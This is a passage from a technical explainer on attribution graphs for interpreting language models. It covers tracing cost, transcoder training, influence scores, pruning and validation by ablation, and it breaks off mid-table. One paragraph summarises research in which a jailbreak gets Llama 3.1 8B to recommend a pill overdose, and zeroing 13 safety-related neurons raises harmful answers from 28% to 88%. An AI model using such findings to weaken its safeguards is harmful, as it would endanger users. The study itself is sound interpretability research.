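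The strengths of the effects are harder to interpret. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" barely changed the logit for "DAG", although both are on the path to it. Reversing "say _A" had a clear effect only when Ameisen and colleagues multiplied its activation by −5. They attribute this partly to the size of the supernodes, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six, and partly to its indirect route to the output. For each supernode, they also chose the range of layers that suppressed the logit most. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that these paths exist and have the right sign, but much weaker evidence that the edge weights measure how much each path matters.

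## The cost of tracing a whole graph

Attribution patching scores every node with a single backward pass, but an attribution graph needs one pass for each node that receives edges. Even a ten-token prompt can require about a thousand passes. This computation limits the length of prompts and the number a study can cover. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts because generating the graphs took so much computation.

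### The loop over targets

The program first runs the model once on the prompt to set up the local replacement model. It then goes through the targets one at a time:

```
for each target t (an output token or an active feature):
    1. place t's encoder vector (for an output token,
       its logit direction) in the residual stream,
       at t's layer and position
    2. run one backward pass with the stop-gradients on
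    3. for each earlier node s, take the dot product of
       s's output vectors with the result of step 2
       at the places where s writes
```

A node's output vectors are the vectors it adds to the residual stream, so a feature's output vectors are its decoder vectors times its activation. In the toy network, only m and y receive edges, so two passes give all five edge weights.

Step 2 takes most of the computation, although a frozen backward pass takes less than an ordinary one because the stop-gradients block the MLP layers, which usually hold most of a transformer's weights, and the queries and keys in the attention layers. Step 3 is quick by comparison. If the stream has 4,096 entries, an edge takes 4,096 multiplications for each layer its source writes to, while a frozen pass through a model with several billion weights takes hundreds of millions for every token.

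Forward accumulation would take about as many passes as backward accumulation, with one for each source instead of one for each target. But each forward pass gives the edges out of a node, so the program couldn't start at the output and work back to the nodes that matter most. Computing full Jacobians would take far more passes than tracing only the active features, because a hundred active features per token, spread over 18 layers, is only five or six targets at each layer and position.

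### A count for ten tokens

Suppose a prompt has 10 tokens and 100 features are active at each. The graph has 1,000 feature nodes, so tracing it takes about 1,000 backward passes, plus a few for the output tokens. If the program runs 256 passes at a time, it needs four batches.

Each pass fills in one row of a table of edges, with an entry for every earlier node. Doubling the number of active features doubles both the number of rows and the length of each row, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of features and the number of possible edges grows roughly quadratically. A graph with 1,000 features has about half a million pairs of features, but a pair can have an edge only if the source is in an earlier layer than the target and not at a later position. If the features were spread evenly over 18 layers, about 260,000 pairs would meet both conditions.

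The number of active features depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an average in the low hundreds per token, and the figure reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku is 235.

| Prompt | Active features per token | Backward passes | Batches of 256 | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.5 million |
| 10 tokens | 235 | 2,350 | 10 | 2.8 million |
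| 100 tokens | 100 | 10,000 | 40 | 50 million |
| 100 tokens | 235 | 23,500 | 92 | 276 million |

Prompt length has a larger effect than the table suggests. Doubling it roughly quadruples the total computation, because there are about twice as many active features and each backward pass covers twice as many positions. Storage also roughly quadruples. At 235 features per token, the full table of edges for 1,000 tokens has about 55 billion entries, or 220 gigabytes at four bytes each.

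### Batches, queues and caps

Most people outside Anthropic who build these graphs can use *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library designed to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, which documents a version built from a fork of the original code, lists a default batch size of 256 backward passes. Batching leaves nothing out of the graph, but a small GPU may not have enough memory for batches that large.

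The other ways to reduce computation trace only part of the graph. By default, circuit-tracer starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those account for 95% of the probability. This can leave out the token a researcher cares about, such as a correct answer to which the model assigns a low probability, so researchers can also choose other targets, including the difference between two logits.

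Much of a full graph is of little use, because pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues avoid computing many of the edges by building the graph adaptively. They begin with the edges into the output tokens and use them to estimate each feature's influence score, which is its share of the unsigned influence on the output. They then run backward passes from the highest-scoring features, update the scores with the new edges, and repeat until they have processed a chosen number of nodes. They treat features they have not yet processed as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

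The risk is that the order of expansion depends on an incomplete graph. A feature's provisional score omits influence that passes through unexpanded nodes, so it can only be too low. The error from any one unexpanded node is small, since the node can't pass on more influence than it has, but many small errors can add up. Suppose 1,000 unexpanded features each have a score of 0.0001, and all depend mainly on the same early feature. That early feature's score could be too low by nearly 0.1, a tenth of the total influence, and the feature might never reach the front of the queue. Adaptive expansion therefore seems riskier when the model combines many weak signals than when a few strong paths explain the output.

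A cap on the number of features limits both the time and the size of the table. PyPI lists a default of 7,500 features, which is about 30 batches. A prompt with 100 active features per token reaches this cap at 75 tokens, and one with 235 reaches it at about 32. On longer prompts, some features stay unexpanded, so the graph doesn't show what activated them.

If the program keeps the unexpanded features as sources, the edges into each expanded node still add up to its pre-activation, apart from constant terms. If it removes them from the graph, the sums are off by whatever those features contributed. In either case, a researcher should be careful about concluding from a capped graph that a feature plays no part in the answer.

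### Memory and time on real models

Hanna and colleagues report memory requirements but not run times. For Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, they recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory, so the model runs on the free GPUs in Google Colab, an online notebook service. For larger models, they recommend up to 40 gigabytes.

This is possible only because the library keeps most of the transcoder on disk. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream with 2,304 entries. A cross-layer feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, so it has about 13 decoder vectors on average. The larger of the two cross-layer transcoders that Hanna and colleagues trained for this model has 2.5 million features, and its decoders contain roughly 75 billion numbers, nearly 30 times the number of weights in the model. The library loads decoders onto the GPU only when it needs them, which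 keeps memory use close to that of the model alone.

Memory can still limit prompt length. Neuronpedia, a website where users can trace graphs without installing anything, initially accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens for Qwen3-4B. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site planned to raise this limit after adding memory optimisations.

The best indication of running time for larger models comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights to find out whether a model chooses a word before it reaches it, such as settling on "accountant" before writing "an". They traced a graph for each example in their datasets, and they say the experiments take around one GPU-day on an H200, which has about 140 gigabytes of memory. The experiments can run with as little as 40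 gigabytes, but much more slowly. Hanna and Ameisen also recommend 3 terabytes of disk space.

One GPU-day is little compute for what they describe as the largest study of feature circuits on open models so far. We can't easily turn it into a time per graph, because it also covers the interventions and other tests. But it suggests that tracing short prompts is practical on models of up to 14 billion weights, if someone else has already trained the transcoders.

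### Training the transcoders

Training is a one-off cost for each model, and it can be much larger than the cost of tracing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate it for cross-layer transcoders on two Gemma 2 models, in hours on an H100 GPU:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

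We can roughly reproduce the first estimate from the sizes above. With one encoder vector and about 13 decoder vectors per feature, 2 million features have about 65 billion weights. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a billion tokens take about 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations. The 9B run takes 18 times as much computation because it uses 2.5 times as many features and three times as many tokens, and its model has more layers and a wider stream.

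The estimates assume that the GPUs run at half their peak speed, and they cover a single successful run. The real total may be higher because the settings need tuning. In a review of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that poor settings can leave many features that never activate. However, Ameisen and colleagues had not yet optimised their code to skip inactive features, which they think could reduce the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers.

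Ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, take less computation to train. For the 2B model, each feature would have one decoder vector instead of 13, so training the same number of features would take about a seventh of the computation. But cross-layer transcoders need fewer features to perform equally well. Ameisen and colleagues found that they performed better or about as well for the same amount of training computation, depending on the metric. Lindsey and colleagues found that they generally did better on GPT-2 with a similar number of weights, though ordinary transcoders were "not dramatically worse". For a group with limited engineering time, ordinary transcoders seem a sensible choice. Hanna and Ameisen used them for all their Qwen-3 models.

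Training choices also affect how much computation every later graph takes. A researcher can get a sparse graph by training a sparser transcoder or by pruning more afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two and recommend a mixture, in which the transcoder has roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as the researcher wants in the final graph. To end up with 20 features per token after pruning, the researcher would start with 100 to 200. A full graph needs a backward pass for each of these, so better graphs take more computation to trace.

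Whether training transcoders is worth it depends on how many graphs people will make. Users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the review, and 210 hours of training spread over that many would come to less than two minutes per graph. For a study of 100 prompts on the 9B model, training would take about 38 GPU-hours per prompt. Researchers can skip this training if a model already has public transcoders, but anyone studying a different model has to train them before tracing the first graph.

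### Tracing neurons instead

Tracing a model's own neurons requires no extra training, but there are many of them and they are seldom exactly zero. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so a ten-token prompt gives about 4.6 million possible targets, compared with about a thousand transcoder features.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) avoids this by choosing the nodes before computing any edges. It runs a backward pass from the sum of the five highest logits and scores each neuron by multiplying its derivative by its activation. It keeps only the neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of that sum, then computes the direct influences among these neurons, the input tokens and the outputs. The backward pass uses RelP, which changes the backpropagation rules for nonlinear steps.

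Like attribution patching, this shortcut can miss a neuron whose effects along different routes cancel, because the neuron's score can fall below the threshold. Marks and colleagues used the same shortcut for features, discarding low-scoring ones before computing the edges of their circuits.

Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 arithmetic prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four H100 GPUs, or about 9 GPU-seconds per prompt. The run's 24 GPU-hours were less than 1% of the estimated time to train a cross-layer transcoder on the 9B Gemma model. The run was this fast partly because they batched the backward passes and processed several prompts on each GPU. By splitting the model across GPUs, they also traced Qwen3 32B, which has more than twice as many weights as the largest model Hanna and Ameisen traced.

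These figures show that one can trace thousands of short prompts without training anything first. They don't show that neurons are faster to trace than transcoder features, because the neuron graphs contain only nodes that passed the threshold. A person can't realistically label thousands of graphs by hand, so Arora and colleagues automatically group neurons with similar inputs and effects and have language models describe the groups.

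Arora and colleagues applied this to about 150 variants of a jailbreak that gets Llama 3.1 8B to recommend taking too many pills. One group of 13 neurons seemed to steer the model towards a safe answer. When they set these neurons to zero, the share of harmful answers rose from 28% to 88% over 50 attempts. The share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%, so the change did some general damage. Still, an increase this large in harmful answers is good evidence that the graphs that take less compute can identify neurons that matter to the model's behaviour.

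## From edge weights to a ranking of features

An attribution graph shows which nodes influence each other directly, but a researcher usually wants to know which of its thousands of features matter most to the answer. Individual edge weights aren't enough to rank them, because a feature with no edge to the output can still influence it strongly through other features. The weights of edges into different targets also aren't on a common scale. An edge weight of 6 matters much more to a target with few other inputs than to one with dozens of inputs of that size.

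Ameisen and colleagues therefore turn the edge weights into shares and add up the shares along every path to the output. They use the resulting *influence score* to prune graphs, choose which nodes to expand first on long prompts, and measure how much of a computation a graph covers.

### The influence score

The calculation takes the absolute value of every edge weight, then divides each by the total for all edges into the same target. In the toy network, the edges into m have weights of 6 from a1 and −4 from a2, which become 0.6 and 0.4. The edges into the output y have weights of 2 from a1, 4 from m and −1 from a2. Their absolute values add up to 7, so they become 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7.

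The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A feature's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output:

| Feature | Direct path to y | Path through m | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.29 | 0.57 × 0.6 = 0.34 | 0.63 |
| m | 0.57 | – | 0.57 |
| a2 | 0.14 | 0.57 × 0.4 = 0.23 | 0.37 |

We can also think of a node's influence score as the probability that a random walk backwards from the output visits it. At each node, the walk chooses one input at random, with a probability equal to that input's share. Every walk ends at a node without inputs, which is why the scores of a1 and a2 add up to 1.

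For a real graph, a program does the same sum with matrices:

```
A[t, s] = |edge weight from s to t| / (sum of |edge weights| into t)
B       = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
score   = Bᵀ·p
```

A has a row for each target and a column for each source. Its k-th power contains the total strength of all paths with k edges, so B covers paths of every length. The vector p contains the model's probability for each output token and zeros for all other nodes. If the graph has two output tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a feature with an influence of 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32.

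The series ends because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, which makes the graph acyclic and limits the length of its paths. In the toy network, A² contains the two paths through m, and A³ is zero. The transcoder for the 18-layer model has 17 layers of features, so the longest path, from a token through one feature in each layer to an output, has 18 edges. A¹⁹ is therefore zero. Multiplying (I − A) by (I + A + … + A¹⁸) gives I − A¹⁹ = I, so the formula with the inverse is exact.

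Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode omits the transpose in the last line. As written, it gives every node a score of zero, because B·p measures the influence of the output nodes on everything else, and output nodes have no outgoing edges. Their text defines the score as a weighted average of the rows of B that belong to the output tokens, which is Bᵀ·p. A program can compute this without all of B by starting from p and multiplying repeatedly by Aᵀ, which amounts to a backward pass through the graph with shares in place of derivatives.

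### What signs and normalisation hide

Ablation puts the toy features in a different order:

| Feature | Influence score | Gradient times activation | Change in y when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.63 | 14 | −6 |
| m | 0.57 | 4 | −4 |
| a2 | 0.37 | −9 | +9 |

The inhibiting feature a2 ranks last by influence but first by ablation, mainly because the influence score only divides up m's current contribution to y, so a2 can't get more influence through m than m itself has. a2 cuts m's pre-activation from 6 to 2. Removing it triples m's contribution, from 4 to 12, and the influence score doesn't count this increase. The score's missing sign matters less, because an unsigned score could still rank an inhibitor first.

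Without the absolute values, we divide each edge by the signed total of its target's inputs. The shares into m become 6/2 = 3 and −4/2 = −2, and the shares into y from a1, m and a2 become 0.4, 0.8 and −0.2. The path sums are then 2.8 for a1, 0.8 for m and −1.8 for a2. Multiplying by y = 5 gives 14, 4 and −9, which is gradient times activation for each feature. The influence score is therefore close to gradient times activation, but with absolute values taken at every step.

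Signed shares are awkward for pruning, though, because they can exceed the whole output, and positive and negative ones can cancel. They therefore don't measure how much of an explanation remains after we delete some nodes. Unsigned shares always lie between 0 and 1, but opposing routes add up instead of cancelling, so a feature that raises the output by one route and lowers it by another can rank highly even if removing it changes almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero. In the toy network, this would raise a1's score to 1 and reduce a2's to 0.

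Inhibition is hardest to see when it switches a neuron off completely. If a2 is 2 instead of 1, m becomes inactive and drops out of the graph, and y is 0. The only edges left are 2 from a1 and −2 from a2, so both features score 0.5. Yet setting a1 to zero lowers y by 2, while setting a2 to zero raises it by 14.

Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where other features suppress "can't answer" features when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model answers a question therefore requires looking at inactive features, which a standard graph leaves out. To find the suppressed features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active on at least one prompt of each pair.

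The ranking also misses features that mainly affect where the model attends. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph for the answer "B" leads back to the letter B and to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that they were crucial. But these features appear to work through attention, which the graph holds constant.

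A low rank can also mean that the transcoder has split one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. If ten features together represent one concept, each gets about a tenth of its influence. This is one reason the researchers analyse groups of features by hand after the ranking.

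Definitions of influence vary between papers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes it as a signed contribution and takes absolute values only when adding up the scores. The sign shows whether a feature supports the answer or works against it.

### Pruning, completeness and replacement

Pruning removes low-ranked nodes first, then weak edges. The program keeps nodes in order of influence score until they account for 80% of the total score. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence score of its target, or by the token's probability if the target is an output. It keeps the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total edge score. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand to get graphs of a readable size, and Hanna and Ameisen use the same ones. With these settings, pruning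 typically leaves about one in 500 edges.

In the toy network the scores add up to 1.57, and a1 and m account for 76% of the total. The printed pseudocode stops before the running total passes the threshold, so it drops a2, the feature with the largest ablation effect. Hanna and Ameisen instead keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold, which would include a2. In a large graph the two rules differ by only one node, and both carry the same risk of discarding inhibitors.

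To measure what a graph covers, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores:

- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens, as opposed to error nodes. In terms of the random walk, it is the probability that the walk ends at a token.
- The *completeness score* looks at the inputs of each node separately. It is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence. In the walk, it is the fraction of steps that don't land on an error node.

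Nodes removed by pruning count as errors. Suppose a1 stands for a token and pruning has removed a2. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a1, which is 0.63. The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that remains, which is 6/7 for y and 0.6 for m. Weighting y by 1 and m by 0.57 gives (0.86 + 0.34) / 1.57 = 0.76.

Replacement is the stricter score because errors accumulate along a path. If every node in a chain gets 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, while replacement is 0.9 after one step and 0.59 after five. This explains most of the difference between the two kinds of transcoder in an example from Ameisen and colleagues:

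| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two transcoders have almost the same completeness. If every step loses an equal share, a replacement score of 0.61 corresponds to about 2.2 steps and a score of 0.37 to about 4. Ameisen and colleagues measured similar average path lengths, 2.3 and 3.7, on the analogy about capitals. So the cross-layer transcoder seems to do better here mainly because its paths are shorter, not because it explains much more of each step.

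The effect of pruning is easiest to see on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for an acronym that the model completes as "IASG":

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes three quarters of the remaining nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. Completeness stays about 0.1 below the threshold, presumably because the transcoder's errors also count against it. A graph of 55 nodes is small enough to read, but almost a third of the input to its important nodes comes from sources it doesn't show.

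The scores also depend on how removed nodes are turned into errors. Lindsey and colleagues add the output of each removed node to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. Two removed features that push a target in opposite directions can therefore cancel inside the error node, in which case the score includes less missing input than if the two were counted separately.

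*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows how the scores change when the transcoder no longer fits the model. Friedman and Song edited the weights of Gemma-2 2B to change a single fact, but kept the original model's transcoder. On prompts about the changed fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only 0.06, so a researcher who looked only at completeness could easily miss the mismatch. On prompts about related facts, neither score changed much.

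Neither score measures whether a person can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies the replacement score to graphs made from a model's own neurons. The score is exactly 1 when the graph includes all the neurons, because they reproduce the MLP outputs without error, but that graph would be far too large to read. The scores are therefore useful for comparing graphs with similar numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders, Gemma Scope, scored higher than the most active neurons, but another family did not.

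### Testing the ranking by ablation

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence score on 20 prompts. They set each feature in each graph to zero, one at a time, and measured how far the model's predicted distribution over tokens shifted. The logarithm of this shift correlated most strongly with the logarithm of the influence score, less strongly with that of the feature's direct edge to the output, and least with that of its activation.

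The result supports counting indirect paths, and it agrees with older findings from image classifiers that an active unit may have little effect on the answer. However, the baselines did not include ordinary gradient times activation. A researcher would most want to see that comparison, because the score takes far less computation.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the influence of features on each other. They again removed features one at a time and measured the relative change in the activation of later features. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence and this change was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers, so 0.72 means that pairs with more influence in the graph usually showed larger effects. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

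Part of this agreement is automatic, as in the acronym experiment. When attention and a range of MLP outputs are fixed, a change can travel within that range only along the paths that an edge includes. Any target that reads the stream inside the range or at its end will therefore almost certainly respond as its edge predicts.

Effects beyond the range are a real test because they depend on whether the model's MLP layers respond the way the transcoder does. In the test of feature pairs, the range covered the removed feature's own layer and the next two. The 0.72 therefore mixes nearly guaranteed results for features in those three layers with real tests for features in later layers.

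The ablation measurements are also imperfect, because fixing the MLP outputs within a range of layers overwrites the ablation's effects on those layers. A wider range captures more of what the feature writes but less of how the model responds. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges for the test on the output, but no single range gives the complete effect of a cross-layer feature. An imperfect correlation may therefore partly reflect errors in the measurement rather than in the ranking.

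### How far the replacement model drifts

The local replacement model matches the original exactly on its own prompt, so testing whether the two work in the same way requires changing that prompt's activations. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both models and compared the results layer by layer. They changed the activations of earlier features, and they pushed the residual stream along directions that features read and along random directions. They held attention constant in both models.

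One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that cosine similarity, the error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however we scale the response, so nearly all of the error here comes from the direction, and the size is about right.

The discrepancies grow as the change moves through later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream vector longer also increases the divisor, which limits the effect on later layers. The replacement model keeps the old divisor, so it lacks this limit. Errors grew in a similar way with ordinary transcoders. Their size error was lower after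 one layer but grew slightly faster with the largest transcoders.

This drift makes a ranking less reliable for early features than for late ones. Errors have few layers in which to grow when a feature is two layers before the output, while a feature near the input may act through a dozen. The influence score puts both on one scale without showing this difference in reliability. But ranking features requires less accuracy than predicting effect sizes, which helps explain how influence can still predict ablation effects better than the simpler baselines.

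Friedman and Song cite 2026 work in which Lange and colleagues questioned whether cross-layer transcoders find the right mechanism in toy models whose mechanism is known. If they don't, a ranking taken from a graph with high completeness and replacement scores can still be a ranking of steps in the wrong computation.

### Independent tests

Friedman and Song also ran the most direct outside test of the ranking. They traced Gemma-2 2B before and after an edit such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Their method selects features that appear or disappear with the edit, prioritizing those whose influence changes most. They compared these features with sets of the same size chosen by influence alone, by activation, or at random.

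Friedman and Song patched each set in the unedited model to try to raise the new answer's logit or lower the old answer's. The table shows the change for the top 5% of features over 24 edits. The filtered columns use smaller sets, matched in size to the set of features that changed more on the edited prompt than on control prompts.

| Features patched | New answer | Old answer | New answer, filtered | Old answer, filtered |
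|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed by the edit | +9.98 | −42.4 | +8.16 | −24.8 |
| Highest influence | +5.90 | −41.3 | +4.94 | −35.3 |

For lowering the old answer, choosing features by plain influence worked at least as well as the more elaborate method, and both worked much better than choosing by activation or at random. This is good independent evidence that the top-ranked features include ones the answer depends on. Influence did worse at finding features that produce a new answer, probably because many influential features support any answer of the right kind, such as any city, so boosting them doesn't favour Rome over Paris.

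Friedman and Song multiplied activations by factors of up to 8 in either direction and used the best factor for each set, so these effects are much larger than simply removing the features would give. Changing a single feature rarely moved the logit much, so the evidence supports the ranking's choice of a group more than the exact order within it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's internal activations. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced two graphs for each prompt, one back from the predicted token and one back from the probe's score, and tested the effect of removing the features that appeared in only one of them. Removing the features found only in the token's graph changed the predicted token in 92% to 100% of cases and left the probe's score almost unchanged. For toxicity in Gemma-2 2B,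 removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token.

The contrast is strong evidence that the choice of target matters and that the graphs contain features with the predicted kind of effect. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases. Because the experiment removed whole sets of features, it provides no evidence about whether a feature ranked 10th matters more than one ranked 50th.

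Mazur and colleagues compared features chosen from a graph with features chosen by co-activation in an image-generation model. They suppressed each set to make the model draw an object in the requested colour, and a person judged the images without knowing which set had been used. Suppressing the graph's features gave the right colour in 82% of images and ruined the object in 14%, compared with 77% and 22% for the features chosen by co-activation. When a vision-language model judged the same images, the difference in ruined objects shrank to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant. The graph was therefore at most somewhat better than co-activation, which is a much simpler way of choosing features.

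Another of their experiments shows that weak edges can matter. On the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph for the cup's blue feature included a few features for red, with edges 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones. Strongly amplifying these red features on similar prompts turned the blue object red in 25% of images, although it more often turned the surroundings red. For some random starting points, the graph did not include the red features, and amplifying them did not recolour the cup. A strict pruning threshold would probably have removed the red features, even though they point to a known fault of such models, which often apply one object's colour to another.

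## Changing what the backward pass freezes, 2025 to 2026

An attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended where it did, because the backward pass treats the attention weights as constants. On many prompts, the attention pattern is the main thing that needs explaining. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found the right token to copy.

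In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added a separate analysis of the attention weights to fill this gap. Other researchers kept attention frozen and changed how the backward pass treats MLP layers, so they could trace a model's own neurons without training transcoders.

### Splitting an attention score

Before the softmax, an attention head gives each available position a score, which is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split this score into contributions from pairs of features. The head computes the query and the key by multiplying the residual stream at each position by a fixed matrix, so the score is

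```
score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k
```

Here x_q is the stream at the position that attends, x_k is the stream at the position it may attend to, and W_QK combines the two fixed matrices. If we write each stream vector as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, a constant and an error, and multiply out the two sums, feature i on the query side and feature j on the key side contribute

```
f_i × f_j × (v_iᵀ · W_QK · v_j)
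```

where f is a feature's activation and v its direction. These products, together with the terms for the constants and errors, add up to the score. The calculation needs no backward pass, although it still treats the divisor in the normalisation step as a constant. In models that rotate queries and keys according to their position, W_QK also depends on the two positions.

Suppose a "yellow" feature has an activation of 2 on the query side, a "banana" feature has an activation of 3 on the key side, and the weight between them is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and examine the largest.

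How much a head attends to a position depends on the scores of other positions as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes across them. The method computes a score for every position, but Kamath and colleagues have to search the scores by hand for the other positions that matter.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

To use these scores, we need to know which heads carried the information along a given edge. An ordinary attribution graph doesn't record this, because each edge adds up all the routes through attention between two features. If five layers of 16 heads lie between the features, and a route can pass through one head or none in each layer, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes.

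Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They considered three ways of doing so:

- Replace each attention layer with a *multi-token transcoder*, whose features the heads carry between positions. With transcoders for the MLP layers as well, this gives a complete replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for both kinds of layer.
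- Train sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs and add their features to the graph.
- Train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and compute derivatives between neighbouring layers.

They chose the residual stream because, with the other two options, reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. However, edges now pass through the real MLP layers, so they lose the linearity that transcoders make possible.

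The contribution of head h to an edge from feature s to feature t, its *head loading*, is then

```
loading_h = a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ · OV_h · v_s) × (attention weight of h from t's position to s's)
```

where a_s and a_t are the two activations and OV_h is the head's OV matrix. The attention weight is still a constant in this formula. The split of the score then explains, separately, where most of that constant came from.

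### How a model checks a statement

In one of their cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", but answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties, and tracing back from "No" leads to a feature for discordant statements. Both get their input from much the same features on the "banana" token, so without the extra step, the graph gives no clear reason for the different answers.

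Different heads carry the edge in the yellow and red cases. In the yellow case, they are what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, where pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score and pairing red with banana lowers it. In the red case, they are discordance heads, which have the opposite signs. So the heads seem to test the match directly, without the model first working out the banana's colour and then comparing it with the colour in the question.

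To check this, Kamath and colleagues boosted a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one, but only in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Because the change entered only through the attention scores, this is good evidence that the heads' attention patterns control the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", which suggests that they check more than colours.

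The method also explains part of how the model answers the multiple-choice question about the Second World War. The heads that carry "B" to the answer attend to "B" largely because of "correct answer" features on the key side. But the graph doesn't show how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the key-side input to between 3% and 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier head stops attending. Freezing attention would prevent this compensation and could therefore exaggerate how much a feature matters.

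### The rules of RelP

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) is an older family of methods that passes the output's value back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step. RelP, short for relevance patching, builds LRP rules into an ordinary backward pass. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed it independently. As in attribution patching, a component's score is its activation, or its change in activation between two prompts, multiplied by a gradient. Only the gradient is different:

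| Step | Forward calculation | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x divided by the root mean square of the stream | Freeze the divisor |
| SiLU | x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function | Freeze σ(x) |
| Attention | Sum of value vectors times attention weights | Freeze the attention weights |
| Product | u × v | Halve the gradient |

The forward run is unchanged. All four rules are meant to make the scores at each layer add up to the output, which is the completeness property of integrated gradients.

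The normalisation rule has the largest effect on this sum. Doubling the whole residual stream also doubles the divisor, so the normalised stream stays the same. The ordinary derivative along the stream's own direction is therefore zero, and so is the sum of gradient times activation over the stream's entries. For a stream with two entries, 3 and 4, the divisor is 3.54 and the first normalised entry is 0.85. For that normalised entry, gradient times activation attributes 0.54 to the stream's first entry and −0.54 to its second. With the divisor frozen, it attributes the full 0.85 to the first entry and nothing to the second.

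SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many recent models use. Its slope at a point can be a poor guide to its value:

| x | SiLU(x) | Gradient times input | With σ(x) frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
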